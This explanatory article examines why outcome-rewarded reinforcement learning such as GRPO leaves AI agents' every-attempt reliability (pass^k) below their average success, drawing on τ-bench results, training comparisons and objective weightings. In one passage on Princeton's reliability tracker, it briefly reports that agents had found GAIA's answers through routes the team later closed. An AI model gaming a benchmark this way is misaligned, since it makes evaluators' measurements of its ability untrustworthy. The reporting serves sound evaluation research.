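# Why outcome-rewarded reasoning training leaves every-attempt agent reliability low

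## Every-attempt success and how training on outcomes works

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns, calling tools and often talking to a user. Developers commonly train agents on outcomes, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The agent attempts a task, and an automatic check gives the attempt a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Agents trained this way can have a good average score and still occasionally fail tasks they usually solve.

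Suppose such an agent handles customer service for an online shop, and a customer wants a refund for a faulty lamp. A tester runs the same request eight times and resets the shop's records before each run. On six attempts the agent finds the order, checks that it qualifies, asks the customer to confirm and refunds the price of the lamp. On one attempt it refunds the whole order, and on another it sends the money to the wrong card. At that rate, a shop that gets a hundred requests like this a day would have to correct about twenty-five refunds.

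### Pass^1, pass^k and pass@k

The per-task success rate, p, is the probability that the agent succeeds on one attempt at a given task. Six successes in eight attempts at the lamp refund suggest a p of about 0.75, but eight attempts give only a rough estimate. An agent with a p of 0.5 would succeed six or more times in about one in seven sets of eight attempts.

Averaging p over the tasks in a test gives pass^1, the average success on a single attempt (many papers write pass@1). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter measure, pass^k. It is every-attempt success, the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It came from code generation, where a programmer can run the tests on ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. An agent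 issuing refunds can't discard failed attempts this way, because every attempt moves money.

For a single task, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators don't know p, so they run the task n times, count c successes, and estimate:

- pass^k as C(c,k) / C(n,k)
- pass@k as 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The lamp refund has n = 8 and c = 6. Of the 70 ways to pick four of the eight attempts, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two attempts failed, so any four include at least one success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

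| k | Ways to pick k of 8 attempts | Picks with only successes | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 6 | 28 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the last row is too low for an agent whose p really is 0.75, since that agent would get all eight right one time in ten. The estimate is crude for a single task, but it is right on average, and over a hundred tasks the luck mostly evens out.

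Raising the observed rate to the power k gives 0.75^4, or 0.32, for the lamp. This shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because lucky samples raise the fourth power by more than unlucky ones lower it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, prints both formulas, so anyone comparing pass^k figures across papers should check which formula was used. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the counting formula requires the attempts to be exchangeable, which they are when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the first refund stayed in the shop's records, the second attempt would be a different task because the order would already be refunded.

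### Why the average is not enough

Two agents can both have a pass^1 of 0.8 but differ widely in pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed. Suppose the first agent succeeds with probability 0.8 on each attempt at every task, while the second always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The first has a pass^8 of 0.8^8, or about 0.17, and the second has 0.80. The order reverses for pass@8, which requires only one success in eight attempts. The first agent's pass@8 is almost exactly 1, while the second's is still 0.80.

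In general, pass^k is the mean of p^k over tasks. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, p^k is smaller than p once k is 2 or more, so pass^k equals pass^1 only when every p is 0 or 1. The consistency gap is pass^1 minus pass^k. These two agents have the lowest and highest pass^8 possible with an average of 0.8, which are 0.17 and 0.80. Where an agent falls in that range depends on how its failures are distributed over the tasks.

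Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example of an agent whose success rate varies between tasks. Three quarters of the time it gets a task it solves with probability 0.2, and a quarter of the time it gets one it solves with probability 0.8. Its average success rate is 0.35. Averaging the fourth powers of the two rates, weighted by how often each task appears, gives a pass^4 of 0.10, nearly all of it from the easier task. An agent with a success rate of 0.35 on every task would have a pass^4 of only 0.015. A relatively high pass^k can therefore come from a minority of tasks that the agent usually solves.

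Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also object that averages cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They measure outcome consistency as the mean of (2p − 1)^2 across tasks, with p estimated from repeated runs. The agent with the same odds on every task would score 0.36, and the all-or-nothing agent would score 1. Outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the consistency gap at k = 2, which is the mean of p − p^2. However, a task the agent always fails scores 1 on outcome consistency and 0 on pass^k.

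Real agents sometimes come close to the all-or-nothing pattern. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had equal pass^3 and pass@3 on one class of tasks, meaning it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. On another class, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. Three attempts are a weak test of consistency, since an agent with a p of 0.9 succeeds three times in a row 73% of the time.

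### The τ-bench family

Much of the evidence on every-attempt success comes from τ-bench and its successors. In each task, the agent talks with a simulated user, a second language model that plays a customer and has private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations, and a document of rules, such as that it may exchange an order only after delivery. (The papers call these rules the "policy", a word that in reinforcement learning means the model itself.) The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

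When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The agent succeeds if the two match and if it told the customer whatever the task required. This check is easy to run, leaves little room for dispute, and works even though no two conversations run the same way. But it can miss rule violations. If the rules require the customer's confirmation and the agent issues a correct refund without asking, the database ends up the same as if it had asked, and the attempt counts as a success.

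In 2024 GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, succeeded on 61.2% of retail attempts and 35.2% of airline attempts. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Retail pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had solved each task either every time or never. Sierra, whose researchers built the benchmark, reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on single attempts in these domains. On its newer τ-knowledge tasks, where the agent must first find the relevant rules in a knowledge base, the best model at the March 2026 launch had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. According to ZenML, which keeps a database of language-model deployments, pass^4 on these tasks has since more than doubled.

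Attempts often fail for mundane reasons. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, read through GPT-4o's conversations from up to five attempts per task. In one retail task, the agent tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed even though the order no longer had the "delivered" status that the rules require. In other conversations, agents left out items the customer had listed, or processed a return when the customer had described an exchange. Some failures began when the simulated user departed from its instructions late in a conversation.

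*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has tools too. The customer's phone is a small program with settings such as airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through changing them. The 114 telecom tasks are a sample from 2,285 that the researchers generated by combining simple faults. Success depends on assertions about the final state, such as whether the phone has service, while retail and airline keep the database check. Having to guide the user made the tasks harder. Pass^1 was 18 points lower for GPT-4.1 than when it controlled every tool alone, and 25 points lower for o4-mini.

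Barres and colleagues found a real case similar to the example of two agents with the same average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same pass^1 in telecom (49%) as in airline, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k grew. They ran every task four times at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick the most likely next token, but the runs still differed. Rounding in the computers' arithmetic can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and after one changed word the conversation continues differently.

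The simulated user also adds some noise to pass^k. Human annotators found simulated-user errors serious enough to prevent success in 12% of retail conversations, 13% of airline conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. If such errors affected 12% of attempts at random, a faultless agent would have a retail pass^8 of 0.88^8, or about 0.36. The errors probably cluster on certain tasks, which would make the loss smaller, and the percentages come from 50 to 100 conversations per domain. Still, part of any measured gap may come from the test rather than the agent. Sierra has since corrected many of the original tasks.

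### One training step

The training algorithm in most of this research is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or a variant of it. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect, and then credits the first model for doing better than the prediction. GRPO does without the second model and compares several attempts at the same task. One step goes like this:

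1. The model attempts a task several times. These attempts are the group. Eight is a common size, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Each attempt gets a reward. In *DeepSeekMath* a learned reward model supplied it; in outcome-rewarded training an automatic check gives 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's score, which papers call the advantage.
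5. Every token the model wrote in an attempt (a token is a word or piece of a word) receives that attempt's score. An update then makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

The formula also has two terms that keep the model from changing too much at once. One clips large changes in a token's probability, and the other penalises distance from a reference copy of the model.

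If the lamp refund were a training task, its group would have six successes in eight attempts. The mean reward would be 0.75 and the standard deviation √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. A successful attempt would score (1 − 0.75)/0.433, or about +0.58, and a failed one (0 − 0.75)/0.433, or about −1.73. Each failure would weigh three times as much as each success, and the group's scores would add up to zero.

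Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the update points from the average failed attempt toward the average successful one. Its multiplier equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when four of eight attempts succeed, 0.43 when six do, and 0.33 when seven do. It is zero when all eight succeed or all eight fail, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds.

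Researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation in step 4. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a bias toward nearly decided tasks. In a group that splits seven to one, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the scores, and a lone failure gets −2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the multiplier becomes the square of the standard deviation, and a seven-to-one group counts for 44% as much as an evenly split one, compared with 66% under GRPO. The division therefore favours lopsided groups relative to the plain reward, although evenly split groups still have the largest multiplier. For an agent that already succeeds on most attempts, the choice affects how strongly training penalises the remaining failures.

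Step 5 matters most for long tasks. Suppose one of the two failed refunds had the right order and customer through nine turns, but the agent chose the wrong card on the tenth. Every token in all ten turns gets −1.73. Likewise, if one of the six successes skipped the confirmation, that careless turn still gets +0.58. Over many groups, good turns should average higher scores than bad ones because they also appear in successful attempts, but this takes many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* says that a reward only at the end may not be enough for complex mathematics, and it also tries a version that scores each reasoning step.

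### Entropy

At each point in an attempt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training changes how spread out these probabilities are, as well as how often the model succeeds. Entropy measures this spread. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard formula, minus the sum of p_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability of the i-th possible token.

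At some point in the refund, the agent might have only two possible continuations, "check the order status" and "issue the refund", each treated here as one token. If both are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), the maximum for two options. It falls to 0.33 at 90% to 10% and to 0.06 at 99% to 1%. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is right, so an agent that checks the status 99% of the time has the same entropy at this point as one that skips the check 99% of the time, even though the rules may make the first nearly always right and the second nearly always wrong.

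Researchers average entropy over all the tokens a model writes. This average usually falls during outcome-rewarded training, and a fall to near zero is called entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, saw it happen quickly when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO. The model's answers became less varied as its entropy fell. Less variety helps a shop's refund agent only if the behaviour that remains is correct.

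### Four explanations for the gap

Training on outcomes raises pass^k substantially in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Where it stays well below pass^1, there are four main explanations:

- **Average reward.** Each success earns the same reward whatever happened on the other attempts, so training aims at a high average and has no separate reason to make success certain.
- **Sharpening.** Training moves probability toward behaviour the model already favours, and mistakes that are part of that behaviour stay in place.
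- **Long episodes.** One reward at the end of an attempt carries too little information about which of its many decisions was the bad one.
- **Written rules.** Breaking a rule often leaves the final result unchanged, so the agent gets little or no training signal against doing it again.

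## What training on outcomes does to every-attempt success

Measuring how training on outcomes affects every-attempt success requires testing the same model on the same tasks before and after the training. Few published results allow that comparison. Many papers report only the average. *LOGIGEN* (2026), for example, reports pass^1 over four runs, which doesn't show how often all four succeeded. Leaderboards compare models that differ in size, data and much else besides training on outcomes.

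### Two models and three training algorithms

*Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by Alibaba researchers, has the fullest before-and-after figures. It proposes a method that corrects failed attempts during training. For comparison, the group also trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, with ordinary outcome rewards, using GRPO and two related algorithms, GSPO and AEPO. GSPO limits changes in the probability of a whole response instead of single tokens, and AEPO uses entropy to balance exploration around uncertain tool calls.

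The evaluation used τ²-Bench (114 telecom, 114 retail and 50 airline tasks) and two task sets put together for the study. In the first set, 150 navigation tasks, the agent looks up three to nine places on a real map service and requests a route through them. The second set has 20 hard tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office and research work, chosen because the untrained Qwen3.5-9B nearly always failed them. The models attempted every task four times.

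Each cell below gives pass^1, then "average pass^k", then the difference between the two, all in percentage points.

| Model | Navigation | Telecom | Retail | Airline | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 22.7 / 14.2 / 8.5 | 36.8 / 21.5 / 15.4 | 45.6 / 35.5 / 10.1 | 31.0 / 16.0 / 15.0 | 18.8 / 15.9 / 2.8 |
| + GRPO | 35.3 / 29.0 / 6.3 | 36.8 / 21.7 / 15.1 | 67.5 / 50.2 / 17.3 | 46.5 / 26.5 / 20.0 | 22.5 / 20.8 / 1.7 |
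| + GSPO | 28.0 / 18.0 / 10.0 | 45.0 / 30.7 / 14.3 | 63.2 / 46.3 / 16.9 | 39.0 / 22.5 / 16.5 | 26.3 / 19.9 / 6.4 |
| + AEPO | 34.0 / 26.2 / 7.8 | 45.7 / 29.2 / 16.5 | 63.2 / 49.8 / 13.4 | 51.0 / 33.5 / 17.5 | 20.0 / 16.3 / 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 39.3 / 26.2 / 13.2 | 92.1 / 89.7 / 2.4 | 82.5 / 71.1 / 11.4 | 60.5 / 47.0 / 13.5 | 26.3 / 19.9 / 6.4 |
| + GRPO | 71.3 / 66.3 / 5.0 | 95.6 / 93.6 / 2.0 | 84.2 / 73.9 / 10.3 | 75.0 / 63.0 / 12.0 | 52.5 / 45.4 / 7.1 |
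| + GSPO | 68.7 / 63.2 / 5.5 | 95.6 / 94.3 / 1.3 | 85.1 / 75.4 / 9.7 | 79.0 / 68.0 / 11.0 | 51.3 / 44.7 / 6.6 |
| + AEPO | 70.7 / 64.8 / 5.8 | 96.5 / 94.5 / 2.0 | 86.0 / 76.8 / 9.2 | 78.5 / 70.0 / 8.5 | 51.3 / 44.9 / 6.4 |

Average pass^k is the mean of pass^1, pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4. It overstates every-attempt reliability because a quarter of it is pass^1, which is ordinary average success. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B's four values in telecom are 36.8, 21.9, 17.5 and 10.5. Their mean is 21.7, about twice the pass^4. The differences in the table understate the consistency gap for the same reason. Leaving pass^1 out of the mean would make each difference a third larger, but it wouldn't change which ones grew and which shrank.

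On the telecom tasks, GRPO raised neither Qwen3-8B's average success nor its consistency. Its pass^1 was 36.84% both before and after training, and its average pass@k fell slightly, from 57.0% to 55.5%. After training, the agent solved 79 of the 114 tasks at least once in four attempts (a pass@4 of 69.3%) but only 12 every time. Chen and colleagues trace many of the failures to the agent trying to operate the customer's phone itself instead of asking the customer to do it. GSPO and AEPO did better with the same model and tasks, raising pass^1 to about 45% and average pass^k to about 30%.

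GRPO improved Qwen3-8B in retail and airline, but the gap between pass^1 and average pass^k widened. Retail pass^1 rose by 21.9 points and average pass^k by 14.7. Airline pass^1 rose by 15.5 points and average pass^k by 10.5. In navigation the gap narrowed, with pass^1 rising by 12.7 points and average pass^k by 14.8.

Training may have widened the retail gap by less than it appears, because the untrained model's retail figures are inconsistent. Its average pass@k is 26.3 points above pass^1, while its average pass^k is only 10.1 points below. With the counting formulas and k up to 4, the first difference can't be more than twice the second. Chen and colleagues may have computed pass^2 and pass^3 from particular attempts instead of all possible combinations of attempts, which would add noise. If the untrained model's reported pass^k is too high, its true gap was larger and training widened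 it by less.

With Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, GRPO raised average pass^k by more than pass^1 in four of the five sets, so the gap narrowed. In navigation, pass^1 rose by 32 points and average pass^k by 40; in airline, they rose by 14.5 and 16. Telecom had little room to improve, and its average pass^k rose from 89.7% to 93.6%. Retail scores hardly changed, and the three figures after GRPO match those of the far larger Qwen3.5-397B to the second decimal place, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. On the 20 hard tasks, where one task accounts for five points of pass^4, the gap grew by less than a point.

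Results on the hard tasks can also depend heavily on when training stops. Chen and colleagues report that GRPO's pass@k and pass^k on these tasks both improved briefly and then collapsed. The same trained model gained little on the other 179 text-only tasks in Claw-Eval, whose types never appeared in its training. Its pass^1 on those tasks rose from 54.3% to 56.6% and its average pass^k from 43.6% to 45.9%, so the gap between the two stayed at 10.7 points.

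### Training that starts from worked examples

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate successful conversations, before training on outcomes. The two stages can have opposite effects on the gap between pass^1 and pass^4. *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results after each stage on τ²-Bench. In telecom, Qwen3-30B-A3B began with a pass^1 of 27.1% and a pass^4 of 17.5%, a gap of 9.6 points. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 80.7% and 55.3%, widening the gap to 25.4 points. Training on outcomes then raised them to 89.5% and 75.4%, nearly halving the gap to 14.1 points. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a wider gap and miss the narrowing during outcome training.

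The next table shows the effect of the second stage alone on their largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, which learned all three domains together.

| Domain | pass^1 | pass^4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 65.0 → 71.0 | 46.0 → 66.0 | 19.0 → 5.0 |
| Retail | 73.9 → 79.0 | 52.6 → 57.9 | 21.3 → 21.1 |
| Telecom | 87.1 → 93.0 | 65.9 → 81.6 | 21.2 → 11.4 |
| Average | 75.3 → 81.3 | 54.8 → 68.5 | 20.5 → 12.8 |

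This is the best evidence that training on outcomes can raise every-attempt success more than average success, but it is uneven. Retail pass^4 rose about as much as retail pass^1, and the airline test has only 50 tasks, so a pass^4 near 50% has a standard error of about seven points.

Gao and colleagues also trained three models on each domain separately, which gives nine more comparisons. Two of these contain impossible figures. In one, pass^3 is higher than pass^2. The other reports a pass^1 of 98.3% and a pass^4 of 84.2%, but when each task gets four attempts, failures on 1.7% of attempts can affect at most 6.8% of tasks. Of the remaining seven, the gap narrowed in four and widened in three, by no more than 2.4 points.

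Whether the gap narrows can depend on a detail of the training setup. Gao and colleagues normally drop the uninformative groups, in which all attempts succeed or all fail. They tried keeping them in an airline run that started from a pass^1 of 60% and a pass^4 of 38%:

- With the uninformative groups dropped, the run ended at 70.5% and 52%, so the gap narrowed from 22 points to 18.5.
- With them kept, it ended at 65% and 40%, so the gap widened to 25.

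Pass@4 was 84% both times. The dropped groups have no scores of their own, so dropping them presumably helps by making tasks with mixed results a larger share of each update. Batch size also mattered. Runs with 512 attempts per step ended with a pass^4 of 52% or 54%, compared with 40% for runs with 256.

Mistakes by the simulated user can also undermine training. When an ordinary open model played the customer in telecom, it sometimes ignored its instructions, and the agent got a reward of 0 for conversations it had handled correctly. Training with this customer lowered the agent's pass^1 from 85.4% to 75.6%. Training instead with a customer model that Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned for the role raised it to 95.6%.

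### Partial evidence from other training runs

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained another version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the original airline tasks and tested it on the newer τ²-Bench ones. They don't give the starting pass^4, so the direct before-and-after comparison is missing, but they do give the figure for several ways of training. Plain GRPO lowered pass^1 from 58% to 54% and ended with a pass^4 of 30%. A variant that normalises rewards turn by turn, still using only the final outcome, reached 68% and 44%. Adding rewards for individual turns, with values calibrated against earlier attempts, brought 69.5% and 53%. That last step added 1.5 points to the average and 9 to pass^4, so two agents with nearly the same average ended up with clearly different consistency. (A single run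 of 50 tasks can't produce a pass^4 of 53%, since each task counts for two points, so this figure probably averages several evaluations.)

*MUA-RL* (2025) reports no pass^k on any benchmark, but it tracks the share of training tasks on which all eight attempts succeed. That share rose throughout training for models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share on which all eight fail dropped. This is weak evidence about consistency, because the models went through the same 165 tasks 25 times and any rise in average success would tend to produce more tasks with eight successes. On τ²-Bench, the largest model's average over four runs rose from 58.2% to 67.3% in retail and from 31.1% to 45.4% in airline.

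Part of the improvement in such runs may come from better recovery after mistakes rather than fewer mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the next actions a 4-billion-parameter model chose in the same situations before and after GRPO training. The trained model chose better than the untrained one in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model also finished the coding task after an inserted error 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

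Zhu and colleagues report pass@k but not pass^k, so their results don't show how often the trained model would succeed on all k attempts. But their result suggests that the type of task matters. An agent that recovers well can still succeed on every attempt at a coding task, where it can rewrite a bad line, but it can't take back a refund sent to the wrong card. The trained model's advantage also shrank when the researchers allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

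### How consistent the leading models are

Companies rarely publish a leading model's pass^k from before and after its training on outcomes. Most published scores are for finished models, so they show how large the gap is today but not what caused it.

Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on two commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass^1 of 97.4% and an average pass^k of 96.1% in telecom, compared with 91.2% and 85.5% in retail and 80.0% and 71.5% in airline. GPT-5.1 scored 77.2% and 62.3% on the same two measures in retail, and 66.5% and 53.0% in airline. Gao and colleagues copied figures from the benchmark's leaderboard that include a true pass^4. In those figures, GPT-5 falls from a pass^1 of 81.6% to a pass^4 of 58.8% in retail, and from 62.5% to 48.0% in airline. All of these models are several releases old. The newer GPT-6 Astra was all-or-nothing on one class of *DMAIC-Bench*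 tasks.

The broadest comparison across models is the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. The tasks were GAIA's 165 questions, which require browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes runs differ. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others,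 but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

These findings compare different models, so they can't isolate the effect of outcome training, because a reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in more than that one stage. The overall reliability score also combines consistency, robustness, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Most models were already almost fully robust to technical faults, so that part of the score had little room to rise.

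The newest figures on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which cover GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among others, make the link between accuracy and consistency look stronger than the summary suggests. They were published after the team closed several routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers and fixed a formula that gave a task no credit for consistency unless all five runs agreed. The four agents with accuracy above 74% now score between 0.81 and 0.87 on outcome consistency, while the eight with accuracy between 44% and 72% score between 0.55 and 0.73. After allowing for the small number of runs, this means success drops from pass^1 to pass^2 by about 4 to 6 points for the first group and 8 to 14 for the second. Even so, the team found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

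An older page of the tracker, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, predates the fix. It lists 13 agents, and all their outcome scores are whole multiples of 1/26, as the old formula would produce. Each score should therefore be the share of the 26 tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. Together with accuracy, that share sets bounds on pass^5. The most accurate agent succeeded on 83.1% of attempts and got the same result every time on 20 tasks, so its pass^5 must lie between 65% and 77%. Another agent succeeded on 78.5% of attempts but got the same result every time on only 13 tasks, which puts its pass^5 between 38% and 50%. The two agents differ by less than five points in accuracy but by at least 15 points in pass^5.

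Some inconsistency remains even without tools, customers or long conversations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are without steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

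That standard is much stricter than ordinary pass^4 because it requires 16 correct answers in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would meet it for only 61% of families. The leading models' errors therefore cluster on certain questions, and 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of slightly older models had got wrong in four tries, which makes consistency harder to achieve on this set than on everyday questions.

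### Whether training delivers reliability

One reading of these results is that training on outcomes fails to deliver reliability. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in retail to two in three while the gap between its single-attempt and every-attempt success grew, and the same happened in airline. Leading models trained by their makers can still score more than 20 points lower when all four attempts must succeed than on a single attempt.

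On the second reading, training makes an agent reliable whenever it raises pass^1 high enough, so an agent with low every-attempt success hasn't finished learning the task. Average pass^k didn't fall in any of Chen and colleagues' runs. With the stronger Qwen3.5-9B, it mostly rose by more than pass^1. One of the telecom agents that Gao and colleagues trained reached a pass^4 of 86%.

The second reading fits the totals well, but some of the narrowing it relies on is arithmetic, because a higher average leaves less room for a gap. An agent with a pass^1 of 60% can lose up to 47 points by k = 4, while an agent with 95.6% can lose at most 12. Dividing the actual gap by that maximum removes the effect of the average. The result is 0% for an agent that solves each task either every time or never, and 100% for one that fails equally often on every task.

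| Gap as a share of the largest possible | Navigation | Telecom | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO (Chen and colleagues) | 55% → 29% | 68% → 67% | 39% → 66% | 75% → 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GRPO (Chen and colleagues) | 56% → 20% | 23% → 32% | 59% → 58% | 49% → 51% |
| Qwen3-235B, mixed domains (Gao and colleagues) | – | 72% → 63% | 48% → 53% | 40% → 11% |

The first two rows use average pass^k and the third uses pass^4, so only the change within a row is comparable. In most cells the share barely moved. Training made failures rarer, which raised pass^k, but the remaining failures were about as scattered across tasks as before. The 8B retail figure depends on the doubtful starting point, and the Qwen3.5-9B telecom figure depends on a gap of about two points.

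The clear exceptions are navigation, for both models, and the airline result of Gao and colleagues, where the trained agents came much closer to solving a task either every time or never. Chen and colleagues describe behavior that may explain the navigation result. Under GRPO, the agent settled into a short routine of searching for the places, requesting the route and answering. When it was asked for a route between two parks and a temple in Taiwan, its search returned a temple of the same name in Beijing. The agent noted that this was probably the wrong temple but requested the route anyway. An agent with such a fixed routine will tend to get the same request right every time or wrong every time.

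## The argument that the reward counts average success

The first explanation for low every-attempt success concerns what training maximises. It has three premises:

1. Training on outcomes maximises the mean of p, because the expected reward on a task is p.
2. Pass^k is the mean of p^k.
3. A change to the model can raise the mean of p without raising the mean of p^k.

If all three hold, a training run can succeed by its own measure and still leave pass^k low.

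An example supports the third premise. Suppose the shop's agent handles refunds and address changes in equal numbers. It succeeds on 95% of refund attempts and 30% of address changes, which gives a pass^1 of 62.5% and a pass^8 of 33%. Refunds account for nearly all of the pass^8. An update then raises the success rate on address changes to 50% and lowers the rate on refunds to 85%. Pass^1 rises to 67.5%, but pass^8 falls to 14%.

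Pass^8 depends heavily on the last few points of p. A task with a p of 0.9 has a pass^8 of 0.43, so raising p from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.57. The same increase adds only 0.1 to the task's average success, as would any other ten-point increase.

### How each objective weights a task

Average success, pass^k and pass@k each average some function f(p) over tasks, where p is the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. A small update to the model changes the objective by the average of f′(p) times the change in p. The derivative f′(p) is therefore the task's weight, meaning how much the objective gains per unit of improvement on that task. For average success, f(p) is p and the weight is 1. The weight is k p^(k−1) for pass^k and k(1−p)^(k−1) for pass@k.

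*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes maximising the mean of log p instead, which gives each task a weight of 1/p. Ordinary supervised training similarly maximises the log-likelihood of the right answers. The paper's method, MaxRL, needs only a one-line change to the usual code. The plain method adds up the contributions of the successful attempts and divides by the number of attempts, while MaxRL divides by the number of successes. This approximates the log p objective, more closely with more attempts per task.

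GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a large group, this is close to √(p(1−p)), so the task gets a weight of about 1/√(p(1−p)). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that the objective f(p) is then 2 arcsin(√p), leaving aside clipping and the penalty for distance from the reference model. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds nearly the same function for GRPO. It also finds that rejection sampling, in which a model trains only on its own correct answers, comes close to maximising log p.

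The table gives the weights for k = 8. The last row is the exact expected weight when GRPO uses groups of eight.

| Objective | Weight | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass^8 | 8p^7 | 0.06 | 3.83 | 7.46 |
| Pass@8 | 8(1−p)^7 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 | almost 0 |
| Log-likelihood (MaxRL) | 1/p | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 2 | 3.33 | 10.05 |
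| GRPO, groups of eight | polynomial in p | 1.86 | 2.33 | 2.61 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the learning rate scales the whole row. Pass^8 gives a task with a success rate of 0.99 about 119 times the weight of a task at 0.5. The average weights the two tasks equally, and MaxRL gives the task at 0.99 half the weight of the task at 0.5.

GRPO therefore does not maximise the plain average, so the first premise is wrong for the most common training algorithm. In expectation, GRPO gives more weight to nearly solved tasks than to half-solved ones, as pass^8 does, though far less strongly. It gives the same extra weight to nearly hopeless tasks, so a task with a solve rate of 0.01 counts as much as one at 0.99. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. By their estimate, dividing by the standard deviation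 raised the share of the training signal going to problems with very high or very low solve rates from 13.9% to 24.7%.

A large weight can come with a small update, because the weight multiplies the change in p that an update can produce, and p has little room to change when it is close to 1. Evenly split groups therefore still produce GRPO's largest updates.

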